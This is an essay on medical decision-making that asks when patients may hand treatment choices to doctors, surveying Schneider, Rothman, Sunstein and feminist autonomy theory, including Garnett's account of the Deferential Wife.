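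More than a quarter of these people preferred not to choose, even though they were not ill and had little to feel guilty about. Freundt and colleagues acknowledge that some may have liked leaving the outcome to chance and treated the other participant's choice as random. When the researchers replaced that participant with a coin toss, the average amount people would pay to choose fell by half. People may have been paying partly to stop another person from choosing for them.

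These experiments do not show that patients who defer to doctors are acting out of character. A surgeon has expertise and may have the patient's trust, while the delegates in the experiments were strangers or algorithms. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues expect people to value choice less when choosing is unpleasant or when they do not want to be responsible. But the experiments help explain why a patient who gladly lets her surgeon decide about an operation might be furious if he had decided without asking her.

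### When the preference is the patient's own

Some patients who seem to defer are only keeping quiet. In *Communicating With Physicians About Medical Decisions*, Adams, Elwyn and colleagues (2012) asked 1,340 American patients over 40 to imagine choosing a treatment for heart disease. Nearly all said they would ask questions (93%) and discuss their preferences (94%), but only 14% said they would speak up if they disagreed with the doctor's recommendation. Almost 70% wanted an equal share in treatment decisions, so most of those patients were not prepared to voice disagreement.

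Of those who would not disagree, 47% feared that the doctor would see them as difficult, 40% thought it would damage the relationship, and 52% worried that it might interfere with getting the care they wanted. For a patient with these fears, "you decide" may be the safest thing to say because it avoids a disagreement. Age, race, education and income did not predict who would stay silent. The sample was not representative, the illness was hypothetical, and the researchers counted unsure respondents as unwilling to disagree. The true share of patients who would speak up could therefore be well above 14%, but it would have to be much higher before doctors could treat silence as agreement.

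Low confidence, like fear, can lead people to hand decisions over. A patient who doubts she can follow the figures may ask the surgeon to decide so that she can end an embarrassing conversation. In this survey, 79% felt able to voice disagreement, so low confidence was probably not the main obstacle for most, though disagreeing takes a different kind of confidence from understanding survival statistics. Poor explanation is another cause. If a surgeon describes two operations without saying what life would be like after each, the patient has little basis for preferring one, and she may seem unwilling to decide when she wants a better explanation.

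People may also stop wanting what they do not expect to get. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. One study in Schneider's review may include examples. Of 102 patients due for a colonoscopy, 22 said that they liked to make medical decisions themselves, but only 9 said they had been mainly responsible for this one. Yet all but two said they had had the right amount of responsibility. The others may not have cared much who decided on a routine examination, or they may have learned not to expect more. Either could explain their satisfaction, so doctors can't use it to tell a settled preference from resignation.

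Researchers could learn more about why patients delegate by changing their circumstances. Adams and colleagues want researchers to test ways of explicitly allowing patients to disagree. If patients then started making their own decisions, fear had probably been holding them back. If they started after receiving clearer explanations, the earlier explanations had been inadequate. A patient who still wanted to delegate after both changes, and said so again on another day to someone not treating her, would more likely have a settled preference.

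It would also help to know whether she cares who decides. Participants in the shapes experiment delegated far more often when the algorithm offered better returns than their own guesses. Similarly, a patient who trusts her surgeon's judgement should hesitate if a less experienced colleague replaces him, whereas someone who has given up might accept anyone. This test works less well for a patient who mainly wants to avoid the burden of deciding, since she may accept any competent doctor. Another clue is whether patients follow the treatment. Adams and colleagues suggest that those who hide their disagreement may be less likely to do so, and a patient who agrees to daily radiotherapy but keeps missing sessions may never have wanted it.

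The surgeon can try a rough version of these tests by explaining the operations again, telling his patient that he will treat her just as well if she disagrees, and asking her again the next day. If she still says "you decide", he has better grounds for believing her. But one reassuring conversation may not persuade a woman whose doctors have ignored her for years, and the surgeon could not tell this from her answer.

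## Whether patients should be made to decide

Even after the surgeon has explained both operations again, waited a day and become convinced that his patient wants him to choose, he might refuse because he thinks she should decide herself. Others would say he should never have asked her to choose. *Revisionism Misplaced* (Rothman 1999) mentions European doctors who think it criminal to ask a woman to choose between losing her breast and losing only the tumour.

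The philosopher Dan Brock distinguished optional autonomy, in which patients are entitled to take an active part in medical decisions but don't have to, from mandatory autonomy, in which they must make the decisions themselves. Schneider (2006), in *After Autonomy*, defines the mandatory version as the view that patients have both a right and "an ethical or social duty" to make their own decisions.

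A patient's duty to decide for herself would not settle whether others may enforce it. Most people think they ought to keep in touch with their parents, but nobody may force them to phone. An argument for mandatory autonomy therefore has to show that patients ought to decide, and a doctor needs a further justification for making them do so.

### Where Schneider finds the duty

Schneider admits that few people openly defend mandatory autonomy in its strongest form. He finds weaker versions in the writings of bioethicists, doctors and patients, and a more pronounced one among his own medical students.

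Some of the pressure on patients to decide comes from how bioethicists define autonomy. In *Bioethics with a Human Face*, Schneider quotes Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel, who wrote that autonomy requires people to assess their own values critically, affirm them on reflection and act on them. A patient who says "you decide" has not visibly done any of this. A doctor who accepts this definition and wants to respect her autonomy may conclude that he needs more from her. In *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill describes an ideal patient of this sort, who wears a suit, sits at the doctor's desk as an equal, hears a full explanation and considers whether to sign.

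Shared decision making can have a similar effect. Lewis (2020) writes in *Getting Obligations Right* that this model requires supporting patients as they consider their options, so that they can reach informed preferences. The requirement applies to the doctor, who can't meet it if the patient won't consider the options.

Rothman thinks Schneider may have invented a straw man. Rothman knows of nobody who advocates mandatory autonomy, and points out that Brock described the mandatory model but favoured the optional one. Schneider himself counts the leading textbook writers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress among the supporters of optional autonomy. Rothman concedes that Jay Katz, a physician who taught at Yale Law School, sometimes exaggerated the need for patients to decide, but Katz's example does not show that the view is widely held.

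Rothman also disputes one of Schneider's examples from practice. Daniel Cohodes, a patient, described a doctor who laid out the facts, shared research papers, ran computer searches for him and made sure he got outside advice. Cohodes found this painful at times but came to feel like a full partner in his treatment. Rothman reads this as a committed doctor educating his patient, and nothing in the story suggests that Cohodes had wanted to be left out.

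Schneider's own evidence makes it doubtful that doctors were forcing many patients to decide, because doctors usually didn't ask what patients preferred. In *After Autonomy*, he reports a study by Clarence Braddock and colleagues of conversations between doctors and patients. Only 9% of decisions met the researchers' standard for a complete discussion. Depending on how complex the decision was, doctors discussed the patient's role in making it 5% to 18% of the time and asked for the patient's preference 18% to 27% of the time.

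Doctors can still press decisions on reluctant patients without believing that patients have a duty to decide. Schneider also cites William Strull and colleagues, who found that 47% of patients wanted the clinician to make treatment decisions without them, while clinicians thought that 78% of patients wanted to help decide. A doctor who wrongly assumes that a patient wants to help decide may give her the choice out of politeness.

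### Protection against abuse

According to Schneider, bioethics began as a reform movement against the arrogance of doctors and medical researchers. Given that history, one could defend mandatory autonomy as a precaution. If doctors may decide for patients who want them to, some will claim that a patient wanted this when she was only frightened or tired. A rule that every patient must decide would remove that excuse.

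Schneider's evidence suggests that this rule would protect patients less than its defenders hope. The studies he reviewed in 1994 found that patients hardly ever refuse treatment because of what doctors tell them when asking for consent. He grants that doctors often ask late and can make the option they recommend sound attractive. But doctors who control the explanation can do the same when patients are required to decide, and then point to the patient's signature as proof of consent. He also asks whether the benefits of informed consent outweigh its drawbacks, a question he says bioethicists seldom raise.

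This is a good reply to the claim that making patients decide would prevent much abuse, but it works less well against safeguards in general. Under optional autonomy the patient keeps her veto, which protects her even if she seldom uses it, because a surgeon who knows she can say no has a reason to explain himself. The danger is that someone will falsely or carelessly claim she has delegated the decision. A hospital could deal with that by requiring the surgeon to record what she said and confirm it with her later, perhaps with a colleague present.

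The precautionary argument would also burden the patient mainly for other people's benefit. She has delegated willingly, and making her choose would protect other patients whose doctors might misrepresent them. Societies sometimes impose inconveniences for such reasons, but a frightened woman might fairly ask why the hospital couldn't supervise its surgeons instead.

### Better health

Another argument is that patients have a duty to look after their health and will do it best by making their own medical decisions. But Schneider has collected considerable evidence that many patients decide badly. In *Aging and Care-Giving* (2004), he told the President's Council on Bioethics, an American advisory body, about watching patients with failing kidneys choose between two kinds of dialysis. Some heard that one kind involved large needles and immediately picked the other. Others chose the needles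 after hearing that the alternative required a tube in the body. None asked which treatment had the lower death rate, and nobody told them.

More explanation does not always help. Schneider and a physician spent up to 90 minutes with each of a group of men in Ann Arbor, discussing whether to be screened for prostate cancer. Some then chose screening on the grounds that prevention is better than cure, although screening finds the disease and does not prevent it. Schneider also cited a study of women choosing treatment for breast cancer. The women had consulted more than five sources of information on average, but among those who said they cared most about survival, only 40% could correctly state how it differed between the treatments.

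These examples show that making a patient decide does not guarantee a well-informed decision, but they don't show that her doctor would decide better, particularly where the treatments differ mainly in how they would affect her daily life. A man who dreads needles may have a good reason to avoid years of them, and Schneider accepts that deciding on a single factor is sometimes sensible. If patients' mistakes were enough to disqualify them, this would count against more than mandatory autonomy. Doctors could also overrule patients who want to decide, and Schneider says nobody wants to go back to that.

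Taking part might improve health in other ways, for example by making a patient more willing to keep up a treatment she helped choose. But mandatory autonomy would need support from evidence about patients who did not want to decide but had to. Patients who take part gladly may do well because of the same traits that make them like taking part. Kehl's results for patients who preferred doctor control support discussing decisions with them more than making them choose.

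The argument is very weak for the woman with breast cancer, because her chances of survival are about the same with either operation. Even if one treatment were clearly better, she might fulfill a duty to protect her health by leaving the decision to someone who knows which one it is.

### Whether the wish to defer is authentic

Some defenders of mandatory autonomy doubt that patients who hand over decisions really want to. In 1994 Schneider asked whether the structure of medicine and the arrogance of doctors had deprived patients "of even the will to claim their rightful authority". If so, a doctor who accepts "you decide" takes advantage of damage his profession has done.

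In *After Autonomy*, Schneider describes how Jack Ende and colleagues asked physicians who should make the decisions if they had a respiratory infection, high blood pressure or a heart attack. Although all three fell within their expertise, the physicians wanted the doctor treating them to take the main role. They were only slightly keener than ordinary patients to decide for themselves, and they became less keen as the imagined illness got worse. This is Schneider's best evidence that patients don't defer only because hospitals intimidate them or because they cannot follow the explanation, since neither is likely to be why physicians defer.

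Patients' own accounts support this. Joie McGrail, whose memoir Schneider quotes, considered whether to make her own medical decisions and concluded that asserting herself would waste energy she badly needed to fight her disease.

This evidence shows that people can sincerely want to defer, but not that a particular patient does. Doctors have spent their careers in a system where patients usually follow medical advice, which may have shaped their idea of how patients behave. Many patients also would not tell a doctor that they disagreed.

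Forcing these patients to choose is still an odd remedy. If a patient defers because doctors have made her timid, a surgeon who orders her to choose is another doctor telling her what to do. She may guess which operation he favours and name it. He would do better to remove the pressure and ask her again. But if he keeps dismissing what she says because he thinks she must want something else deep down, he takes away the final say he is trying to restore.

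### Answering for one's own life

There is also a moral argument for mandatory autonomy that doesn't depend on benefits to the patient. The argument is that adults should direct their own lives and take responsibility for them, and that they should not burden others with their hardest decisions. In 1994, Schneider mentioned both ideas, along with the obvious reply that a patient exercises her autonomy when she declines to decide.

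That reply answers only part of the argument. Someone who appoints a surgeon to decide for her can take responsibility for that choice, as a client does when hiring a lawyer, but she may still have treated the surgeon unfairly. Her right to hand over a decision does not oblige anyone to accept it. Schneider complained in 2006 that bioethicists had been so busy freeing patients from doctors that they overlooked how seriously patients take their obligations to other people, so he can hardly reject an argument because it rests on such an obligation.

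Deciding for a patient burdens some people more than others. The daughter in Walker's example, whose father told her to choose his treatment, may spend years wondering whether she chose wrongly. A surgeon has training, colleagues to consult and some emotional distance, and recommending operations is part of his job. The father perhaps owed his daughter some effort to say what he wanted. A patient who tells her surgeon what matters to her and then asks him to choose imposes much less on him than the father did on his daughter.

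So the moral argument does give some patients a duty, but it is a duty to consider the person they ask to decide. That person can release them from it by willingly agreeing. If he isn't willing, he can refuse on his own behalf, without a theory about how adults should live. The claim that people should answer for their lives is harder to dismiss for decisions that a doctor has no special knowledge about, such as whether a few more months would be worth the treatment. Even then, it implies at most that the patient ought to think about the question. A doctor would need a better reason than the patient's moral improvement to keep pressing a dying patient for an answer.

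### Rothman's defence of patient autonomy

Rothman's position is closer to Schneider's than the tone of his review suggests. He wants patient autonomy to be "optional rather than mandated", and accepts that some doctors may put too much on patients and that some patients may be happier leaving decisions to their doctors. But he objects to treating this as the main problem, and says he could not think of a worse time than 1999 to retreat from autonomy.

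He thought patients still had little authority. Doctors knew far more than even well-informed patients. Medical schools taught students how to get information from patients but spent much less time on how to give it. Managed care, in which insurers limit treatment to control costs, had left many doctors with ten minutes per patient and a financial interest in what they recommended. A patient who trusted her doctor might therefore have been trusting her insurer without knowing it. Medical progress was also creating more decisions with serious trade-offs, such as whether to have a genetic test or whether to operate on someone in their nineties.

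Rothman thought Schneider's remedies were too weak. Schneider proposed clearer guidelines, and Rothman asked who would write them, since insurers and patients' groups would want different things. Schneider's book closes with rules for doctors about not keeping people waiting, introducing themselves and saying please. Rothman objected that good manners don't change who holds power.

Rothman also objects that Schneider says patients "largely" want information and a "substantial number" do not want to decide, but does not say how to weigh one group against the other. He asks whether doctors should have one standard for an educated young woman with breast cancer and another for an older woman with less schooling. But a doctor who asks each patient what she wants does not need separate standards. The later surveys give some support to Rothman's priorities, since patients whose role differed from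 the one they wanted more often had too little say than too much.

Rothman's argument is about what medical schools should teach and what reformers should worry about. Timing could justify telling doctors in general to involve patients more, but it is a poor reason to refuse this woman, who knows the choice is hers and has asked a surgeon with no stake in the answer.

### Sunstein on required choice

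The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, one of the researchers behind the shapes experiment, argues that making people choose can be paternalistic, meaning that it overrides their wishes for their own good. In *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014), he thinks the usual contrast between choice and paternalism is often illusory. People may prefer not to choose because they have little attention to spare, lack information or know that they may be biased. An institution that makes them choose anyway overrides their choice not to, which Sunstein calls choice-requiring paternalism. In *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic* (2017), he adds that this may badly compromise people's autonomy.

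Sunstein says only that those who insist on choice "may well" be acting paternalistically, and whether they are depends on their reasons. A surgeon who won't choose because he thinks deciding will strengthen his patient's character is being paternalistic. If he won't choose because he has no idea how she would feel about losing a breast, he is admitting that he would choose badly. If he is worried about a lawsuit, his reason is selfish but not paternalistic.

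Sunstein thinks required choice is sometimes justified, depending largely on decision costs (the time, effort and distress of choosing) and error costs (the harm from a wrong decision, whoever makes it). Requiring people to choose makes most sense when choosing is fairly easy for them and anyone deciding on their behalf would probably make worse mistakes. He also counts the value of learning and of developing one's own preferences, which can favour required choice.

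In the breast cancer case, some of these considerations favour making the patient decide and others count against it. Deciding may be very distressing for her. But a surgeon who doesn't know that she cares for a disabled brother could easily choose the wrong operation. Once he has asked about her life, that risk falls, and the case for making her choose weakens. She would probably learn little of use from choosing, since she may never face this decision again. Someone newly diagnosed with diabetes will have to make similar decisions every day, so her doctor has a better reason to make her practise.

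Sunstein's test may leave out the question of authority, however. The parents in Darwall's example were wrong to pester their daughter into eating broccoli, even if it would have benefited her. Similarly, a surgeon could find that requiring a choice had the lower total burden and still have no authority to impose that choice on a patient who had asked him to decide. The test is better suited to an institution designing a procedure for thousands of people, because the institution can't find out in advance what each of them wants.

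For such institutions, he favours a compromise in many contexts, which *Requiring Active Choosing Is A Form of Paternalism* calls "simplified active choosing". People are asked to choose but may take a default instead. A pension scheme can do this easily by putting anyone who has no preference into a standard fund. A surgeon can come close by asking for his patient's preference and offering to recommend an operation if she has none, but she must still agree to it.

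*Affording Choice*, a New Rambler review of Sunstein's book on the subject, reports that he also argues nobody could cope with active choices about everything. This is a practical problem for mandatory autonomy. A hospital patient cannot choose every antibiotic, scan and stitch, so a supporter of the duty has to say which decisions it covers. It would most naturally cover those that matter most to how a person lives, but very ill people often want to make those decisions least.

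### When having an option is a burden

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued in *Is More Choice Better Than Less?* (1982) that an extra option can harm even people who are free to ignore it. Options take time to understand and can cause worry. They also change what people are responsible for. If no test exists for a genetic condition, parents whose child has it have been unlucky. Once a prenatal test is available, others can blame them for not taking it or for continuing the pregnancy, and that blame can pressure them to choose as others expect. Ignoring the test doesn't protect them from blame, because ignoring it now counts as a choice.

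David Velleman, another philosopher, develops this idea in *Against the Right to Die* (1992). If someone invites you to dinner, you can accept or decline, but you can no longer be absent by default. This usually hardly matters, but it matters a great deal if the offer is euthanasia. Once a sick man has that option, he is alive by choice, and relatives who find his care exhausting may expect him to justify the choice, which he did not have to do before. Given how they now see him, he may have good reason to choose death, although he would have been better off without the offer. Velleman therefore opposed establishing a right to euthanasia, even though he thought some patients had good reason to die.

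The philosopher James Stacey Taylor argues that certain options can sometimes reduce a person's ability to act autonomously, according to Metapsychology's review of his book, *Practical Autonomy and Bioethics*.

These arguments point to a drawback of optional autonomy that its supporters can easily miss. The surgeon's patient may refuse to choose an operation, but she can't undo having been offered the choice. If she later regrets losing her breast, she will know that she could have kept it. Some of the French parents who were glad that doctors had decided about their babies had been spared knowing that they could have chosen differently. The surgeon could spare his patient that knowledge only by hiding one of the operations, which would take the choice away from every woman who wanted it.

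An option to delegate can be a burden too. If a hospital tells all its surgeons to offer to decide for their patients, a woman who wants to choose her own operation first has to turn down her surgeon's offer, and she may worry that he will take it as a lack of trust. Patients who are afraid to disagree with a doctor might accept an offer they did not want. Relatives could add to the pressure by asking why she won't leave it to the expert. A surgeon with a full waiting room also has a reason to make delegation sound sensible.

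This supports mandatory autonomy better than most of the arguments Schneider considered. If no patient could hand over her decision, nobody could pressure her into doing so. But the rule would burden patients who sincerely want to delegate, perhaps half of all patients by some surveys. The pressure is also less dangerous than in Velleman's case, because a patient who gives in can usually still change her mind before the operation, while one who has accepted euthanasia soon cannot.

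If a surgeon waits for patients to ask him to decide, he puts no pressure on those who want to decide themselves, but shy patients who would like his help may never ask. If he asks all his patients whether they want him to decide, each of them has to give an answer. He can make either answer easier by asking before he says which operation he prefers, and by promising to spend the same amount of time with them whichever way they reply.

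## Whether a person who defers still governs their own life

In 1973 the philosopher Thomas Hill described a woman who defers to her husband on nearly everything, not just on a single operation like the surgeon's patient. The Deferential Wife, as Hill called her, wears what her husband likes, invites the guests he prefers, has sex whenever he wants to and moves to another city for his career, giving little weight to the friends she leaves behind. She seldom forms interests of her own, and ranks them below his when she does. She agrees with feminists that women are men's equals, but she thinks a wife's proper role is to serve her family, and she is happy and proud to do it well.

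Many people feel that the Deferential Wife is not running her own life, but it is hard to say why. Real women in such marriages often depend on their husbands' money or fear their anger, and then their circumstances keep them from running their own lives. Philosophers usually assume that nobody threatens the Deferential Wife and that she has decent alternatives. Michael Garnett admits in *Ghost-Written Lives* that this is unrealistic, but the assumption isolates the case of a woman who defers because she wants to. Enoch's two senses of autonomy do not obviously explain what is missing, because her life fits her deepest commitments and she has the final say, since she could refuse her husband tomorrow.

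Serene Khader (2020) notes that feminist theorists have conflicting intuitions about women who believe that wives should be submissive. Some think these women show that a traditional life can be autonomous, while others reject any theory that implies this. The dispute also matters to surgeons, because if deferring always reduces people's control over their own lives, this is true even of a patient who is sure she wants to defer to her doctor.

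### Endorsing one's own deference

According to procedural theories of autonomy, whether a person is autonomous depends on how she relates to her desires or how she came to have them, not on what she desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Harry Frankfurt held that a desire is a person's own if she identifies with it wholeheartedly at a higher level. By this test, a smoker's craving is not his own if he wishes he did not have it, but the Deferential Wife's desire to serve her husband is her own, because she is glad to have it.

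One objection is that a hypnotist could implant both a desire and the person's approval of it. John Christman's version therefore depends on whether the person would feel alienated from the desire if she thought critically about how she had acquired it. Marilyn Friedman treats autonomy as a matter of degree. She thinks that even a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of her religious beliefs can be autonomous if those beliefs are what she really cares about, though less so than someone who rejects norms that devalue autonomy.

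These theories distinguish governing oneself from governing oneself well, so nobody can dismiss a woman's choice as not really hers just because they think it is a mistake.

Their weakness is that her approval may have the same source as her deference. The philosopher Paul Benson describes a successful eighteen-year-old student who spends a great deal of time and money on her looks because she has absorbed the idea that her worth depends on them. If she considered how she came to believe this, she might see nothing wrong, because she would be judging by the same standard. In *The Abnegated Self*, Nellie Wieland imagines someone who wants whatever another person wants, and who accepts a reason as her own only if it is also his. Her approval of her desires would also depend on him. If the Deferential Wife approves of deferring because her husband thinks wives should, her approval reflects his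 opinion.

### Answering for it

Andrea Westlund (2011), in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, looks instead at how a person responds to criticism. In her view, a self-governing person holds herself answerable to other people for the commitments she acts on. Westlund compares two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position, and argues that only the woman who is prepared to consider and respond to criticism of it, even if she remains unconvinced, is self-governing.

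Westlund asks only that the first woman be open to the possibility that she can't defend her commitments, so she doesn't have to win the argument. Westlund calls deference deep when a person takes every challenge to be directed through her at someone else. If a friend asks the Deferential Wife why she gave up her old life and she can only pass on her husband's reasons, her deference is probably deep. Skill at arguing isn't enough to meet the condition, because a deeply deferential person may argue well without feeling that she owes anyone an answer. People who are too overconfident to imagine being wrong also fail it. But someone who has never been challenged can meet it, and Westlund points out that most people have some values that nobody has questioned.

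Westlund's answerability condition lets a devout or traditional woman count as autonomous without counting everyone who approves of her own deference. Benson (2011), in *Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy*, supports the general approach but doubts that it is as neutral as Westlund hopes, because a person who holds herself answerable must apply some standard of when she owes an answer, and people disagree about such standards. She must also think herself competent and worthy to give an answer. Westlund replies that a person can resent the idea of owing anyone an explanation and still, in practice, hold herself answerable for that attitude.

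In *Answerability*, Natalie Stoljar makes the more serious objection that answerability may be sufficient for moral responsibility but not for autonomy. Benson's student could defend the fashion industry's standards fluently because she has absorbed them so well. Similarly, a servant might explain thoughtfully why he stays in service and still spend every day doing as he is told.

### False beliefs and social position

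Substantive theories hold that some values or circumstances are incompatible with autonomy, however carefully a person has reflected. Daventry (2020), in *Respecting the Oppressed in the Personal Autonomy Debate*, explains that on Stoljar's theory the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy because false norms motivate her, particularly the idea that a woman's worth depends on pleasing men. Hill himself thought she lacked self-respect because she failed to treat herself as a moral equal.

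Marina Oshana thinks people are autonomous only if their position in society gives them real power over the important matters in their lives. The Deferential Wife lacks autonomy, she writes, "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient". Oshana's more extreme example is a woman under the Taliban who accepts her situation, though she is not allowed to support herself, has no legal custody of her children and cannot travel without a male relative. Her acceptance does not give her control over any of these matters. By contrast, a newly released prisoner who would rather go back to prison can be autonomous, because merely wanting others to direct him does not put him under their direction.

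Garnett has doubts about both theories. He asks why acting on false values should count as failing to govern oneself, since a country can govern itself badly without anyone else governing it. Oshana's theory explains the woman under the Taliban much better than it explains the Deferential Wife, at least as philosophers have defined her. If the wife could regain control just by saying no, then her own attitude keeps her subservient, whereas Oshana's theory is mainly about other people's power.

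Some of the disagreement may arise because each side uses the concept of autonomy for a different purpose. Martin (2024) observes in *Toward An Expressivist View of Women's Autonomy* that procedural theorists often link autonomy to respect and freedom from coercion, so they want many people to count as autonomous. Others use the concept to criticise unjust societies, and a theory that counts nearly everyone as autonomous may hide the damage those societies do.

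### Garnett on being ruled by another person

Garnett thinks theories of autonomy face a dilemma. Some define self-government as government by a person's true self. But people's characters vary so much that deference can be part of someone's deepest self, and then her true self governs even when she defers. Garnett calls this the problem of the plastic self. Other theories replace the true self with another requirement, such as correct values. They must then explain why having correct values is a way of governing oneself rather than a separate good, which Garnett calls the intension problem.

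His solution is to define self-rule as the absence of rule by others, an idea he finds in Oshana. He must then say what it is for one person to rule another, and he starts with robbery. A robber who says "your money or your life" gives his victim a strong reason to hand over her money. She would have had an equally strong reason to give him her ring or stand on one leg if he had demanded that instead. The Deferential Wife treats her husband's wishes the same way, though he makes no threat. If he had wanted different guests, she would have felt just as bound to invite them.

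Garnett says a person shows practical deference to another when she is disposed to treat his wanting something, whatever it is, as in itself an especially weighty reason to bring it about. The reason must be especially weighty because someone who gives a little weight to everybody's wishes is not under any particular person's rule. The disposition is in the Deferential Wife's own mind, but Garnett thinks it creates a real relationship in which her husband rules her. Garnett can therefore explain her loss of autonomy without deciding what her true self is like or whether her values are correct.

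On this definition, following an expert's judgement is different from deferring to her will. In Garnett's example, he takes whatever medicine his doctor recommends. She recommends medicine X and leaves the room, and he sees an email on her screen revealing that she hates him, wants X to harm him, and thinks medicine Y would be best for him. If he still trusts her expertise, he should take Y, because he is following her judgement about his health. He would defer to her will if he took Y because she wanted him to, even though she had told him X was better for him. Garnett accepts that relying on someone's judgement can undermine autonomy in other ways, but he does not try to explain when. His definition also leaves it unclear whether anyone could defer in this way to an AI system, which may not want anything.

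Love is different too, because it responds to a person's interests. Garnett imagines a woman whose difficult, elderly father wants to live with her, although he would be better off in a care home. If she takes him in just because he wants it, she is obeying him. If she acts out of love, she must consider how much a refusal would hurt him, but she may still refuse.

Garnett also describes a Doting Wife, who puts her husband's interests far above her own but will not help him keep smoking. He thinks that she governs herself and that the problem with her marriage is injustice, since both spouses look after his interests and neither looks after hers. Devotion itself does not destroy autonomy, because if it did, the parents of every baby would lose theirs.

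An observer may find it hard to tell whether a person is deferring. Some people defer without appearing to, because they always find a good reason to do what their partner wants. Others only seem to defer. Garnett imagines a woman who has always wanted a grand house, expensive clothes and a traditional marriage, and who chooses a husband with the same tastes. She does everything he asks, but if he proposed moving to a beach hut in Bermuda, she would look for another husband.

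### Choosing to defer

The obvious reply to Garnett is that the Deferential Wife, unlike the robber's victim, gives herself the reason and can take it back. Garnett accepts this, and concludes that she is autonomous in one way but not in another. He compares her to a woman who has always dreamed of serving in the army and freely enlists. The soldier must follow orders and cannot leave, but she chose this life. Borrowing terms from the philosopher Clare Chambers, Garnett says that the soldier has second-order autonomy, because she chose who would make her decisions, but lacks first-order autonomy, because she does not make those decisions herself. The Deferential Wife is in a similar position, except that she is free to change her mind.

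Garnett argues that second-order autonomy, such as choosing to defer, does not fully make up for giving up one's own decisions, because a fully self-authored life needs both kinds of autonomy. In Garnett's example, a young man dreams of becoming an architect, but his father tells him to take over the family farm, and he obeys because he thinks a son should. He never decides that he was wrong, but he often imagines the other life. He has more control than he would if his father had forced him at gunpoint, yet he is still living by his father's plan. Garnett calls his life partly "ghost-written" and compares him to a novelist who chooses to use someone else's plot. She remains in charge of the book but is less fully its author than if she had devised the plot herself.

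The comparison is persuasive about degrees of authorship, but it does not show that less authorship is worse for everyone. The son still longs to be an architect, so his life also lacks something he cares about. The Deferential Wife has no such longing, so to say that she is worse off, Garnett has to assume that authoring one's own life is part of living well, even for people who do not want to. Raz's view of autonomy is close to this, but Scanlon could reply that choosing for herself means little to the Deferential Wife.

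### A patient, a monk and a husband

The woman with breast cancer passes nearly all of these tests. She has thought about who should decide, can explain why she trusts her surgeon, and can stop him on the morning of the operation. Stoljar would have grounds to object if she trusted the surgeon because she had learned that women should not question doctors. On Garnett's account, she keeps her first-order autonomy as long as she follows the surgeon's judgement about what would suit her.

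Her case is less clear than Garnett's example of the two medicines, because the surgeon may not think either operation is better for her. Suppose he says he would rather remove the breast because he enjoys that operation more. If she agrees in order to please him, she is deferring to his will. But if she agrees to settle the question, and would have accepted a coin toss, she gives his wishes no special weight. Patients who hide their disagreement for fear that the doctor will find them difficult may be closer to the Deferential Wife than a patient who openly says "you decide". They treat the doctor's displeasure as a reason to comply, and because they act from fear, they are also partly in the position of the robber's victim.

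A monk who vows to obey his abbot is more like the soldier. If he has considered the vow for years and is free to leave, procedural theorists will probably call him autonomous. Westlund would ask whether he would consider a friend's criticism of the vow or just refer the friend to the abbot. Oshana would ask whether he still controls things like his money, travel and visits to his family, and he might control very little. Wieland counts some religious devotion as willful self-abnegation, such as that of believers who see themselves as vehicles of God's will and may even give up moral responsibility for themselves.

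According to Garnett, whether a monk who obeys his abbot still governs his own life depends on why he obeys. If he thinks the abbot understands the spiritual life better than he does, he is following an expert. If he joined because he wanted to pray and work the land, and would leave if the abbot turned the monastery into a hotel, he is following his own plan. But the purpose of his vow may be to give up his own will, so that a foolish order binds him as much as a wise one. In that case he deliberately gives up first-order autonomy.

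The monk might reply that he never aimed to be the author of his life. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* makes a related point about women in Egypt's Women's Mosque Movement, whose ideal is to perfect their moral capacity. It argues that theories centred on self-government, including Oshana's and Westlund's, cannot make sense of how these women act. Garnett can still say that the monk has given up something good, but to persuade the monk, Garnett would have to show that it is good for someone who is trying to live without it.

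Suppose a man's wife decides where they live, how they spend their money and whom they see. Stoljar's point about false norms of womanhood does not apply to him, and Oshana would have little reason to call him subservient if he had his own income and could easily leave. But he may be as much under his wife's rule as the Deferential Wife is under her husband's. For Garnett, this depends on what he does when he wants something. If he does not care about curtains or holidays, he can let his wife choose without giving her wishes special weight. But if he longs to live by the sea and drops the idea just because she prefers somewhere else, he is deferring. A single argument about where to live would not show whether he generally defers. Garnett suggests watching over time whether a person's choices respond to the reasons that person gives or only to the other person's preferences.

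The husband's case also reveals a gap in Garnett's account. If he leaves everything to his wife because he thinks she is a better judge of what is good for him, he is trusting her judgement and so does not count as practically deferential. Yet he seems to direct his life no more than the Deferential Wife does. Garnett can allow for this, since he claims only that practical deference is one way of losing autonomy. But most patients who rely on doctors trust the doctors' judgement, so his argument cannot show how much of that trust is too much.

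### What a loss of autonomy would justify

Garnett claims only that the Deferential Wife is worse off in one respect. He allows that some deferential lives may be better on balance than some independent ones, and that her choice of marriage may deserve the same respect as other people's autonomous choices. If he is right, she has some reason to want more say in her life, but a duty to take it would need a separate argument. Daventry is inclined to think that people have a moral obligation to protect their own autonomy. She adds that those who cause or benefit from oppression have at least as strong an obligation to restore the autonomy it has damaged. Even if people have a duty to protect their own autonomy, it would hardly apply to the surgeon's patient, who gives up no first-order autonomy by trusting the surgeon's judgement about one operation.

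It is harder still to justify interference by other people. Christman worries that calling someone non-autonomous removes her protection against paternalism. Daventry answers that having the authority to govern oneself differs from actually doing so, and probably requires less. A person may have that authority just because she is capable of governing herself, even if she seldom does. One can therefore think that the Deferential Wife has little control over her life and still deny that anyone else may take control of it. Martin likewise holds that someone's diminished autonomy does not necessarily justify disrespecting or excluding her.

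Consent may be an exception. Garnett thinks that only first-order autonomy matters to whether consent is valid. Someone high on hallucinogenic drugs cannot consent to anything, even if she took them freely. He imagines the Deferential Wife requesting euthanasia mainly because her husband wants it, or replying "ask my husband" when researchers invite her to join a complicated medical study. He doubts that her consent would be valid in such cases, but he also sees that treating her as unable to consent could be deeply disrespectful, and he leaves the question open. A surgeon with this worry could talk to her alone and ask what she would want if her husband had no opinion. Families often take part in a patient's decision without controlling her, so her wish to involve her husband would not be enough to make her consent doubtful.

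Garnett draws his strongest conclusions about people who cause others to defer. He thinks it is normally wrong to teach daughters to defer to men's wishes, or servants to their masters', and that anyone committed to promoting self-authorship should want to undo such dispositions, though he does not say whether the state should help. By the same reasoning, a doctor should not teach his patients to please him.

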